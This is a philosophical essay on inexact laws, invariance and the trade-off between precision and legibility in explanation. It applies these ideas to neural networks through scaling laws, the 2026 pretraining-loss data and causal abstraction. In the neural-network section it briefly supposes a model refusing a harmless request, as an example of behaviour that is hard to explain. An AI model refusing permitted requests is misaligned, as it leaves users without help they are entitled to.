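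Earman and colleagues reply that the law of gravitation describes one force on a body, not how the body moves. When you stand on a bathroom scale, it measures the pull of gravity on you, although the total force on you is about zero. Cartwright doubts that such separate forces exist, and Lange gives one reason to take this doubt seriously. The energy of an electric field is proportional to the square of its strength, so two equal fields pointing the same way together have four times the energy of one. If each field had its own energy, the total would only double. The energy seems to belong to the combined field, so it can't be evidence that the separate fields are real.

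Both sides can agree that physicists need more than laws to predict the motion of any real object, and that the extra assumptions can introduce errors. Earman and Roberts claim only that the laws of typical fundamental theories would be strict if those theories were true. A law stated without exceptions may still give slightly wrong answers, as with Newton's law of gravitation, which physicists replaced with Einstein's.

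They do identify a real advantage of physics. Physicists can often estimate and correct their errors with the same theory they used to make the prediction. For example, an astronomer who ignores every force except gravity can use Newton's theory to work out how small the other forces must be for a prediction to reach a given accuracy. Ecologists cannot use the species–area law to calculate how much a storm or a new predator will change the number of species.

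### Invariance

In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), the philosopher James Woodward argues that a generalisation can explain things without being a strict law. It must be invariant, meaning that it continues to hold when something changes one of its variables from outside. He calls such a change an intervention if it affects the outcome only through that variable. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but moving the needle by hand will not cause one, so the barometer doesn't explain the storm. Heating a gas in a rigid container, however, does raise its pressure, in line with the gas law.

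Invariance, unlike strictness, comes in degrees. The van der Waals equation corrects the ideal gas law for the size of molecules and the attraction between them, so it also works in many conditions where the simpler law fails. For one mole of carbon dioxide in a one-litre container at 27 degrees Celsius, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of about 25 bar and the van der Waals equation about 22, which is closer to the true value. Woodward thinks the more invariant generalisation usually provides the better explanation, because we can use it to work out what would happen in a wider range of circumstances.

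A relationship can be very exact and still have little invariance, meaning that it fails under many changes in conditions. Woodward takes an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who imagined testing a car on a flat, dry road. The driver might find a very accurate relationship between the position of the accelerator pedal and the car's top speed. But the relationship would fail on a hill, in a headwind or after a mechanic had adjusted the engine, while the physical principles behind the engine would still hold.

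This matters to people who use the species–area law to plan nature reserves, because they need to know what happens when someone changes a reserve's area. If *z* is 0.25, halving the area should eventually reduce the number of species by about 16 per cent. But a good fit across existing islands doesn't establish this, because larger islands may have more species partly for other reasons, such as more varied habitats.

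Woodward's account doesn't provide a new ranking of the sciences. One generalisation is more invariant than another if it survives all the same changes and others too, but often each survives changes that the other does not. So there may be no answer to whether the species–area law is more invariant than a law about prices.

### Laws that would survive a change in physics

Lange still calls some inexact generalisations laws. He requires a law to be reliable, meaning close enough to the truth for its intended purposes. Boyle's law, for example, says that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. Its discoverers didn't know every cause of small departures from it, but they knew enough to use it well at ordinary pressures.

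For Lange, the laws of a science are a set of generalisations that would all remain reliable under any change that is relevant to the science and consistent with the set. On this account, the species–area law could still hold if some laws of physics were broken. Birds with organs that slightly weakened gravity to help them take off would break the laws of physics, but smaller islands would still be harder for stray birds to find, so the species–area law would still hold. If many animals could fly and navigate as well as aeroplanes do, they would break no fundamental law of physics, but the size of an island might make little difference to how many of them reached it, and the species–area law could fail. Lange does not count this against the law, because the other laws of the field rule out such animals. One of these is that wider stretches of sea are harder to cross.

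If Lange is right, the species–area law doesn't owe its status as a law to physics, because it would survive some changes that the laws of physics would not. Such robustness wouldn't make its errors any smaller. On his definition, a generalisation that is typically wrong by 30 per cent could still be a law if its users can tolerate that. The definition also depends on what researchers in a science are interested in, so they might protect a weak law by taking an interest in fewer changes.

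Lange leaves open whether there are any laws about species on islands. If area and distance matter much more than anything else, a simple formula may be reliable enough. But ocean currents, predators, rare storms and the shape of each island may matter just as much, in which case ecologists would have to study islands one at a time.

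## The trade-off between precision and legibility

An explanation is legible if a person can easily read it, remember it and reason with it. Making an explanation more legible often makes it less exact, and people accept inexact explanations largely because they are legible. A list of the species on each surveyed island would have no exceptions, but nobody could remember it, and it wouldn't help with an island that wasn't on it. The species–area law's estimate of how many species an island has is often off, but the law fits on one line and a student can apply it in a minute.

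### Limits of memory and attention

In *How to define levels of explanation and evaluate their indispensability* (2016), the philosopher Christopher Clarke gives the example of a nation at war. A lower-level account would have to describe what each of several thousand soldiers, civilians and politicians did. No human could keep all of that in mind, let alone tell it to someone else, so in practice we need the higher-level description.

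People also simplify when they could easily cope with the detail. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, relies on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory of memory and decisions. According to this theory, people store a detailed record of what they see or read and, in parallel, a simple "gist" of its meaning, and they prefer to decide using the least precise version that still makes a meaningful distinction. A computer model might put the chance of rain at 6.1342 per cent, but someone deciding whether to go to the beach needs only "essentially no chance". To choose between two days with chances of 6 and 20 per cent, they would need slightly more detail, namely which day is less likely to be wet.

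### The least error for a given length

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of the mathematics of information, gives the smallest error that a description of a given length can have. The "rate" is the length in bits, and the "distortion" is the average error. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, write the shortest possible length for an average error of at most *D* as

*R*(*D*) = min *I*(*X*; *X̂*).

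Here *X* is the true value, *X̂* is the value a reader reconstructs from the description, and *I* is the number of bits of information each gives about the other. The minimum runs over all ways of describing *X* that keep the average error within *D*.

For a quantity that follows a bell curve with variance *σ*², the least possible average squared error is

*D*(*R*) = *σ*² × 2^(−2*R*).

With no description, the best guess is the mean, and the average squared error equals the variance. One bit of description leaves 25 per cent of that error, two bits leave 6.25 per cent and three leave about 1.6 per cent. Suppose daily temperatures in a month vary around 15 degrees with a standard deviation of 3. Each bit halves the typical error, from 3 degrees to 1.5, then 0.75, then 0.375, but no description of finite length removes it completely. The first bit removes four times as much error as the third,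 which is a good reason to keep descriptions short.

An obvious way to use one bit is to record whether the day was warmer or cooler than 15 degrees. The best guesses are then 17.4 degrees for a warmer day and 12.6 for a cooler one, and about 36 per cent of the variance remains, compared with the limit of 25 per cent. To get closer to the limit, we have to describe many days together. For 100 days at one bit each, the writer and reader could agree in advance on a list of 2¹⁰⁰ possible temperature records, and the writer would then send only the number of the best-fitting record. Cover and Thomas find it somewhat surprising that describing days together helps even when the days are independent of one another.

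A description lies on the rate-distortion curve if no other description of the same length has a smaller average error. Most descriptions lie above the curve, often because they give details that hardly matter. Suppose we want to describe a household's monthly spending on rent, food and phone calls, which vary independently between households with standard deviations of £400, £200 and £50. The table shows how much of the total variance remains if we divide the bits in different ways and use them as efficiently as the theory allows.

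| Bits for rent | Bits for food | Bits for phone calls | Total bits | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 99% |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 99% |

The best three-bit description omits phone calls. Cover and Thomas prove that, in general, the best short description assigns no bits to quantities that vary less than a certain threshold. The six-bit description in the last row is twice as long as the best three-bit description and leaves about nine times as much error, so an explanation can be both long and inaccurate. Such an explanation can be made both shorter and more exact, but shortening one that is already on the curve always increases its error.

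Length in bits is only a rough guide to legibility. The message about 100 days of temperatures would be a number of up to 31 digits, which a reader could decode only with an impossibly long lookup list. "Mild, with a cold spell in the last week" probably lies well above the curve, but anyone who speaks English can use it.

The curve also depends on how we measure error. Cover and Thomas point out that shifting a recording of speech slightly in time produces a large squared error, although the recording sounds much the same. In an explanation, the errors that matter are those in what the reader wants to predict. In the four-state cycle, the odd/even and low/high readings each took one bit, but only the odd/even reading was enough to predict its own next value.

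### Vagueness and certainty

Rate-distortion theory assumes that the writer knows the true value, but a forecaster doesn't, and so has to trade precision against certainty. If the forecast for tomorrow is 15 degrees with a standard deviation of 3, "14 to 16" will be right about 26 per cent of the time and "9 to 21" about 95 per cent, but the second range is too wide to help anyone decide whether to take a coat.

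People seem to make this trade without being told to. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found that people who answer questions from memory adjust how coarse their answers are to balance being accurate against being informative. Yaniv and Foster argue in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* that the same two aims compete when people estimate quantities. Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, model a guess as a compressed version of all the possibilities a person has in mind, which brings the psychology close to rate-distortion theory.

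People can give up too much accuracy to be informative. When they know very little, any answer they are confident in may be too vague to be worth giving. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people in this position often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, even though they could be as vague as they liked. Some avoided the problem by saying "don't know" when that was an option. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern argues in a co-written forum post that people who give ranges that are too narrow may be trying to say something useful rather than being overconfident. This is a fair defence of the speaker, but a listener who takes precision as a sign of knowledge will still be misled.

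### When less detail explains more

Many philosophers think that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, not just make it easier to use. Robertson and Wilson list several virtues that philosophers have claimed for higher-level explanations, including that they are more "proportionate" to what they explain. The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced this idea in 1992. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) describes his best-known example, in which a pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck at red targets and no others, pecks at a scarlet one. "It was scarlet" is a more precise explanation than "it was red", but it leaves out that she would have pecked at any other shade of red.

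Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* turns this into a test. One possible cause "screens off" another if the effect would still have happened with the first but without the second. If the target had been red but not scarlet, Sophie would still have pecked, so red screens off scarlet. If it had been coloured but not red, she would not have pecked, so "coloured" does not screen off red. A proportional cause contains enough to produce the effect and nothing unnecessary. Yablo applies the same test to the mind. If you would have winced at a pain whatever brain state had produced it, the pain is a better candidate for the cause of the wince than the particular brain state that did produce it.

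Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with saying that the target's being scarlet caused Sophie to peck. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* sets out three views: the claim is false, it is true but a poor explanation, or it is true but misleading in conversation. Even the third and mildest view gives us a reason to prefer "red", because someone who hears "scarlet" may wrongly predict that Sophie will ignore a crimson target.

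More seriously, the test may favour causes that are too general. Sophie would also peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or stimulated part of her brain with electricity. Saying that she either saw a red target or had one of these things happen to her covers more of the cases in which she pecks, but hardly anyone would call it a better explanation. Similarly, "Socrates died because he drank poison" is more general than "Socrates died because he drank hemlock", but not obviously better. Yablo later suggested weighing proportionality against how natural a property is, but this requires some way to decide which properties are natural.

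Woodward now holds the weaker view that proportionality allows coarse variables but does not require them. He thinks a complete physical explanation would satisfy proportionality best. But no one ever has such an explanation, so the best available one is always at a higher level.

### Whether the advantage is only ease

Clarke examines a common argument that higher-level explanations would still offer something to people with unlimited memory and attention. Suppose a strip of litmus paper turns red in hydrochloric acid. We can learn from the explanation "the solution was acidic" that other acids would have had the same effect, which we can't learn from "it was hydrochloric acid." Many philosophers conclude that no lower-level explanation could give us this extra understanding.

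Clarke replies that this may be true of typical lower-level explanations but not of all of them. We could replace "acidic" with a list of every possible acid ("hydrochloric acid, or sulphuric acid, or …"), much like Fodor's list of every physical form of money. The list covers the same solutions as the word, so it is just as general. The word's only advantage is that it is easier to grasp, and that depends on the reader. For example, when *Q* and *W* are positive, *Q* > *W* means the same as (√*Q* + √*W*)(√*Q* − √*W*) > 0. Most people find the first much clearer, but a trained mathematician sees at once that they are equivalent. Someone with unlimited mental powers would find the word and the list equally easy to grasp.

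Whether the list counts as a lower-level explanation depends on what "lower" means. Clarke finds that, besides ordering levels by size or by detail, philosophers have called a state lower if it consists in an arrangement of small parts, or if it fills a causal role. The list describes arrangements of small parts, but it is no more specific than "acidic", so defenders of the original argument may be able to reject Clarke's objection by ordering levels by detail. Clarke also doesn't claim to have shown that higher-level patterns are unreal.

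The word and the list lead to the same predictions, but the list may be infinitely long. Using the word makes the explanation much easier to understand without making it less exact, which is a large advantage for actual people.

### Choosing variables by the length of a program

In *Defining and Evaluating the Degrees of Abstraction in Explanations with Kolmogorov Complexity*, Lemeire and Buijsman (2025) try to define exactly when a general variable is a good one. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of 1,000 binary digits that repeats 0001 has a very short program, "repeat 0001 250 times". A random string of the same length has no program much shorter than the string itself. Lemeire and Buijsman extend this measure to concepts. The complexity of "red" is the length of the shortest program that can tell red things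 from everything else.

They call a variable uniform if we can't split it into narrower ones without making the total description longer. "Square" is uniform, because dividing squares into small and large requires specifying a size, which the original concept doesn't involve. Their invented word "redow", meaning red or yellow, is not uniform. Any program for redow already has to test for red and for yellow, so splitting it doesn't make the description longer. "Brightly coloured" also covers several colours, but a program can test for it with a single number for brightness, so it counts as uniform.

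The best explanation then uses the largest set of cases that includes the one in question, always has the same outcome and can't be split without loss. If Sophie pecks at every red target, "scarlet" is too narrow, and "red or food or a tickle" is ruled out because it can be split into its parts without loss. This answers the objection about causes that are too general. Lemeire and Buijsman also want to apply the idea to AI systems. When a neural network recognises coffee in a photograph, "dark brown" is too specific a reason if the network also recognises lighter coffee, and "rounded shapes" is probably too general.

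Lemeire and Buijsman acknowledge that no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in every case, and that the result depends on the programming language. Translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed length, which hardly matters for long descriptions. But the descriptions of "red" and "redow" are short, so that fixed length could be larger than the difference between them. For example, the colour scale they use for brightness records hue as an angle that starts and ends at red, so a simple test for red has to accept two separate ranges, one near 0 degrees and one near 360. Red then looks as easy to split as redow, although starting the scale at a different colour would avoid this.

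The definition also allows no exceptions. If Sophie ignored one unusual shade of red, "red" would no longer qualify, though most people would still accept it as the explanation. Lemeire and Buijsman choose among equally accurate explanations. Deciding how much error to accept in exchange for a shorter explanation is a different problem, closer to the one rate-distortion theory addresses.

### How much detail helps which reader

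Broniatowski concludes that no single measure can capture how understandable an explanation is for everyone. People with good mathematical skills get more from percentages and fractions and are less prone to bias when using them to make decisions. People who enjoy mental effort more tend to answer more consistently when researchers word the same risky choice differently. In one study of machine learning, users with a background in computer science, especially those with doctoral training, were more likely to find a system useful and trustworthy if they understood how it worked.

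Broniatowski reports that experts rely on gist more than novices do when they make decisions in their own field, because they know which details to ignore. Suppose three programs classify online accounts, half of them malicious and half harmless, and are right 73.2, 52.4 and 26.7 per cent of the time. A novice would probably call the last one the worst. An expert would see that the program with 52.4 per cent is hardly better than tossing a coin, while the one with 26.7 per cent would be right 73.3 per cent of the time if we reversed its answers. The expert's summary is simpler than the three figures, but forming it takes knowledge that isn't in the figures.

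Simplicity doesn't always help. Broniatowski cites an experiment in which people used a model limited to a few variables to make it easier to understand. Their predictions did not improve, and they may have become worse at correcting the model's mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. Much of the other evidence in the review comes from research on risky choices and on reading stories, so it is a less certain guide to how people use scientific explanations.

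### The feeling of understanding

Broniatowski also reports that people have more trust and confidence in a model, and understand it better, when its output emphasises the gist. But people would probably also trust a clear gist that was wrong, and they are poor judges of how well they understand things. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips. After writing out step by step how some of the devices worked, the participants typically gave themselves lower ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called their initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

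*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, 2023) reports later experiments in which people also lowered their ratings of their own understanding after trying to explain something unrelated. This suggests that the attempt may make people doubt their understanding in general, as well as revealing a gap in their knowledge of one device.

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may be subject to the same illusion, because feeling that you understand something is different from understanding it. Writing out an explanation can expose missing steps, but a complete and fluent explanation may still be false. To find out, someone has to use it to predict new cases and count the errors.

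## What can be stated exactly about a neural network

Mill thought that even with a perfect theory of human conduct, we would lack the data to predict what people do. Engineers have the opposite problem with neural networks, because they have nearly all the data but lack the theory. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) lists four things that determine how a network learns: its architecture (the arrangement of its arithmetic), its training data, its task (a formula that scores its outputs), and its learning rule (which adjusts the weights to improve the score). Biologists have to infer the equations that govern a cell from observation, but engineers wrote the equations that govern a network and can record every weight and activation at every step of training.

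Researchers can copy a network, change one weight in the copy and give both versions the same input. Any difference between the outputs then comes from that weight. Nobody can run such a controlled experiment on a brain or an economy. However, the experiment requires access to the weights, which the developers of many leading models keep private.

In practice, two runs of the same network on the same input can differ slightly, because computers round numbers and the rounded total can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they split long sums between many processors, and the order of the additions can depend on how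 many users' requests the chip is handling at once. The difference is usually negligible, but a language model writes one word at a time, and if two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one comes next and so the rest of the text. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of the additions, which usually slows the network somewhat.

Anyone with the weights can therefore predict a network's output almost perfectly by running it, but this doesn't explain the output. If a model refuses a harmless request, a record of the billions of multiplications that led to the refusal doesn't show which features of the request mattered. Running the network also gives no advance warning, because the calculation that predicts the output is the same one that produces it, as in Wolfram's irreducible automata. No one can run every possible input, either. A model with a vocabulary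 of 50,000 tokens, which are words or fragments of words, has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs that are only ten tokens long.

Simon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to a theory is complexity, not a lack of access. This seems right for people who have the weights. They already have the lowest-level description, and they need one with fewer variables that still predicts something they care about.

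### A scaling law for loss

The most successful description of this kind uses only a few numbers for the whole network. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is called pretraining, and measure its errors by its loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 100 per cent gives 0, 50 per cent gives 0.69 and 10 per cent gives 2.30. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over all the tokens in a test text.

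A scaling law relates the loss to the size of the training run. A common form is

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*).

*L* is the loss after training, and *C* is the compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can be sure whether the sentence will end with "chocolate" or "cheese". The rest, *A* × *C*^(−*α*), is the reducible loss. The constant *A* sets its size, and the exponent *α* sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. The formula assumes that developers divide the compute sensibly between a larger network and more text.

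If *α* is 0.05, ten times the compute leaves 10^(−0.05), or about 89 per cent, of the reducible loss. A hundred times leaves 79 per cent and a thousand times leaves 71 per cent. Halving the reducible loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. The loss falls slowly but regularly, so developers can train several small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a large one before they pay to train it.

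Loss is regular partly because it averages over so many tokens. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* looked at individual examples and found sudden rises and falls during training that the overall curve often doesn't show. This is a reason not to treat a smooth curve as evidence that the model is learning everything smoothly.

The law is less reliable when extrapolated to much more compute, because nobody knows *E*. Suppose one model has a loss of 1.00 and another, with ten times the compute, has a loss of 0.95. The next tenfold increase should bring the loss to 0.903 if *E* is 0, or to 0.905 if *E* is 0.5. These predictions are nearly the same, but after ten tenfold increases from the first model, they would be 0.60 and 0.67.

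### From loss to abilities

Most people care less about a model's loss than about what it can do, such as whether it can find a mistake in a program. Loss can fall even as a model's answer goes from right to wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 40 per cent and each of three wrong answers 20 per cent. After more training, it gives the right answer 45 per cent and one of the wrong ones 50 per cent. Its loss is lower because the right answer has become more probable, but it now picks a wrong one.

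Later training creates a larger gap. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the learning rule strengthens whatever earned a high score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The table gives figures for four models from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press account of Kaplan's post. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

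| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 is the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3 have higher capability scores. Someone who knew only the losses would have expected GPT-4o, o1 and o3 to be about equally capable.

Loss predicts scores much better among models whose later training is similar. 机器之心 gives both figures for seven Claude models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased. Their losses run from 0.250 down to 0.225, and their scores from 169.9 up to 186.3. A straight line through the seven points typically misses a score by about 1.6 points. But three older Claude models, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279. Extending the line to that loss gives a score of about 155, while the models scored 130, 132.9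 and 140.5. Seven points are not many, and later training also improved during those months, so reinforcement learning may explain part of the good fit.

Particular abilities are harder to predict than an overall score. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of loss. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports that he associated fluent conversation with a loss of about 0.99, useful step-by-step reasoning with 0.91, and solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics with 0.76. He expects new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

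Exactness therefore doesn't fall steadily from lower to higher levels in a neural network. The arithmetic is exact, and the network's average loss follows a simple curve quite closely. Whether the network can do one particular thing is a narrower question, and the answer is harder to predict.

### The break of 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argued that developers should compare their models by loss and use it to help set shared safety standards. OpenAI has recorded the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of its own code, which it kept out of their training. For METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.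 The ratio depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

We would not expect this from a fixed scaling law. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible loss shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly drop gets smaller. Either compute grew much faster in 2026, the training method improved, or something was wrong with the measurements. OpenAI plotted loss against the date, but Raschka would have liked to see it plotted against compute. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from more compute and how much from a better training method.

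Even a guess is hard because the value of *E* is unknown. GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761. With our exponent of 0.05, moving from the first loss to the second along a single curve would take about 31 times the compute if *E* is 0 and about 6,200 times if *E* is 0.5.

Training methods have improved. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of the public data and published methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If these gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute needed in 2019. Patel and Han compared the models on simple tests of ability, because losses aren't comparable between models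 trained on different data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates for language models generally, which suggest that efficiency improves by a factor of around three or four each year.

We can add this to the scaling law by replacing *C* with *gC*, where *g* is the efficiency of the method. If *g* triples in a year, the reducible loss falls by about 5 per cent with no increase in compute. Some improvements also help large runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Tom Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If the advantage grows steadily between those sizes, the exponent rises from 0.05 to about 0.056, which changes the shape of the curve.

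OpenAI's break has a fairly ordinary possible explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, the company fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. This fits the dates, though gw doesn't claim to know that it is true. The break may also be partly an artefact, a possibility that Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord raised. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI's test sample is small and that the figures may not allow for a change in how the models divide text into tokens, but doubts that the break is an artefact.

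Anthropic's losses show a weaker version of the same change. According to 机器之心, the loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year, and its best internal model had reached 0.225 by November, a fall of about 0.043 a year. This comparison exaggerates the change a little, because the earlier models are dated by their release, while the last is dated before any release. Anthropic used a different test text from OpenAI, so the two companies' losses can't be compared directly.

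Capability indices show no matching break, according to Techkoll. Researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, for example by reasoning in writing before they answer. If such improvements raised the scores while loss was nearly flat, and pretraining became the main driver in 2026, the scores could have risen steadily throughout. METR presents this only as a possible explanation.

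The scaling law still holds for a fixed training method, but a good fit to past models is weak evidence about future ones, which may be trained differently. In Woodward's terms, the law is invariant under changes in compute but not under changes in method, much as the relationship between a car's accelerator and its speed fails after a mechanic adjusts the engine. The scaling law's condition is more definite than those of many ceteris paribus laws. A developer knows whether it has changed its method and can fit a new curve with a few small training runs, while an economist who suspects that people have changed their habits can't do the equivalent.

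The connection between loss and ability may be even easier to break, because developers could break it on purpose. Kaplan's main worry about Pachocki's proposal is what would happen if loss became a limit. As 机器之心 explains, a developer could adjust the end of pretraining so that the measured loss looked worse while the finished product stayed just as good. It could also train a smaller model and rely more on reinforcement learning. Using loss to judge ability would then make it a poor guide to ability.

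### A mechanics of learning

Scaling laws summarise experiments, much as Kepler's laws summarised the observed motions of the planets before Newton derived those laws from gravitation. Simon and colleagues want a comparable mathematical theory for neural networks, which they call learning mechanics, that starts from the learning rule and predicts what training will produce. They argue from five bodies of work that this theory has begun to emerge.

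One consists of simplified networks that mathematicians can solve completely. Consider a network with just two weights, *a* and *b*, which multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*. Suppose the right answer is always *s* times the input, so training should make the product *u* = *ab* equal to *s*. If the weights start out equal and change in small steps that reduce the squared error, *u* changes at the rate

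d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*).

Progress is slow at first because *u* is small, then fast, then slow again as *u* approaches *s*. Starting from *u* = 0.001, the network gets halfway to a target of 1 after 3.45 units of time and halfway to a target of 2 after 1.90. Larger networks of this type, which only multiply and add, likewise tend to learn the strongest patterns in their data first. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows how a fixed learning rule can produce a sudden improvement.

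Another approach is to study limiting cases, such as a network with infinitely many units in each layer. Physicists similarly treat a gas as if it had infinitely many molecules, which simplifies the equations.

Simon and colleagues also point to simple laws that researchers found by experiment, including scaling laws and the "edge of stability", which concerns how large each training step can be. Suppose the error is a parabola, ½*kw*², where *w* is a weight and *k* measures how sharply the error curves. A step of size *η* down the slope replaces *w* with (1 − *ηk*)*w*. If *ηk* is more than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last and training diverges. In many experiments, the sharpest curvature rises during training to about 2/*η* and then stays near that value, although the training procedure doesn't explicitly limit the curvature.

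The step size is one of many settings, or hyperparameters, that engineers choose before training, often by trial and error. In another line of research, scientists are trying to isolate the effects of these settings. They have already found rules for adjusting the settings as a network gets wider, so developers can tune a small model and use the results for a large one.

The last body of work concerns behaviour that recurs in different systems. For example, networks with different designs often learn similar representations of their data. Simon and colleagues compare this to the universality of critical exponents, which are the same in carbon dioxide and xenon. Physicists can explain that agreement by renormalisation, but there is no equally complete explanation for networks.

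The programme aims to predict averages and other broad statistics, not every weight. Simon and colleagues therefore compare learning mechanics to physics. They compare mechanistic interpretability, which studies the parts inside a trained network, to biology, and expect the two fields to help each other. The comparison resembles Comte's ranking of the sciences, in which the more general science comes first and living things have features of their own.

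The resemblance to physics is a reason to try the programme, but only weak evidence that it will succeed. Researchers in almost every quantitative field, including economics, use simplified cases, limits and empirical laws. Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that theory still plays little part in everyday practice, and they list predicting scaling laws as an open problem. A stronger argument for the programme is that researchers can run much better experiments in deep learning than in economics, because they can record everything and repeat a run with one thing changed.

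The training data may be the hardest part to describe exactly. Researchers can read every sentence a model learned from, but Simon and colleagues concede that nobody has found a simple way to characterise such data. A theory of learning that needs the whole internet as an input would be exact but too complicated to understand. Simon and colleagues also expect the theory to fail for many small or specially built networks, which they accept in exchange for a simple account of the large ones.

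Even if learning mechanics succeeded completely, it would leave many questions about individual models open. Two models could have the same loss and broad statistics, and one might give a user instructions for making a weapon while the other refused. Physics has a similar limit, since the laws of mechanics apply to every heart but a doctor can't learn from them where the valves are. Learning mechanics might one day predict how much training a network needs before it can add two numbers, but someone would still have to look inside a particular network to find out how it adds them.

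## Testing whether a simple algorithm describes a network

A network that adds three numbers correctly might add the first two and then the third, start with the last two, or combine all three at once. Researchers can't tell which from its answers, because all three methods give the same total. So they change something inside the network and check whether the output changes as it would if the network used a proposed algorithm.

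The theory behind this test is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network. As with coarse-graining, two routes to a prediction must agree, but here they must also agree after such a change. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that researchers can test claims about a network's inner workings unusually strictly because they have such complete access to it.

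### Swapping part of one calculation into another

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. The proposed algorithm first computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. Suppose researchers think a group of activations holds *S*. They run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record those activations. Then they run it on (1, 2, 3) but replace the same activations with the recorded ones, a swap called an interchange intervention. In the algorithm, this changes *S* from 3 to 9 and leaves *c* at 3, so the predicted output is 12, and the swap succeeds if the network also outputs 12.

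One success proves little, because with these inputs a network that first added *b* and *c* would also output 12 (1 + 11). Taking the activations from (4, 6, 9) instead would distinguish between the two orders of addition.

| What the swapped activations hold | Output with activations from (4, 5, 6) | Output with activations from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| *a* | 9 | 9 |
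| *a* + *b* | 12 | 13 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 16 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 19 |

The full test covers every pair of inputs. The share of swaps that come out as the algorithm predicts is the interchange intervention accuracy.

An older method, probing, trains a small extra model to read a variable from the activations. The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues shows that a probe can find information the network never uses, whereas a swap tests whether changing the activations changes the output. The paper also applies swaps to two networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The network that was right 88 per cent of the time partly followed a step-by-step logical algorithm, while the one that was right 46 per cent of the time showed no such structure.

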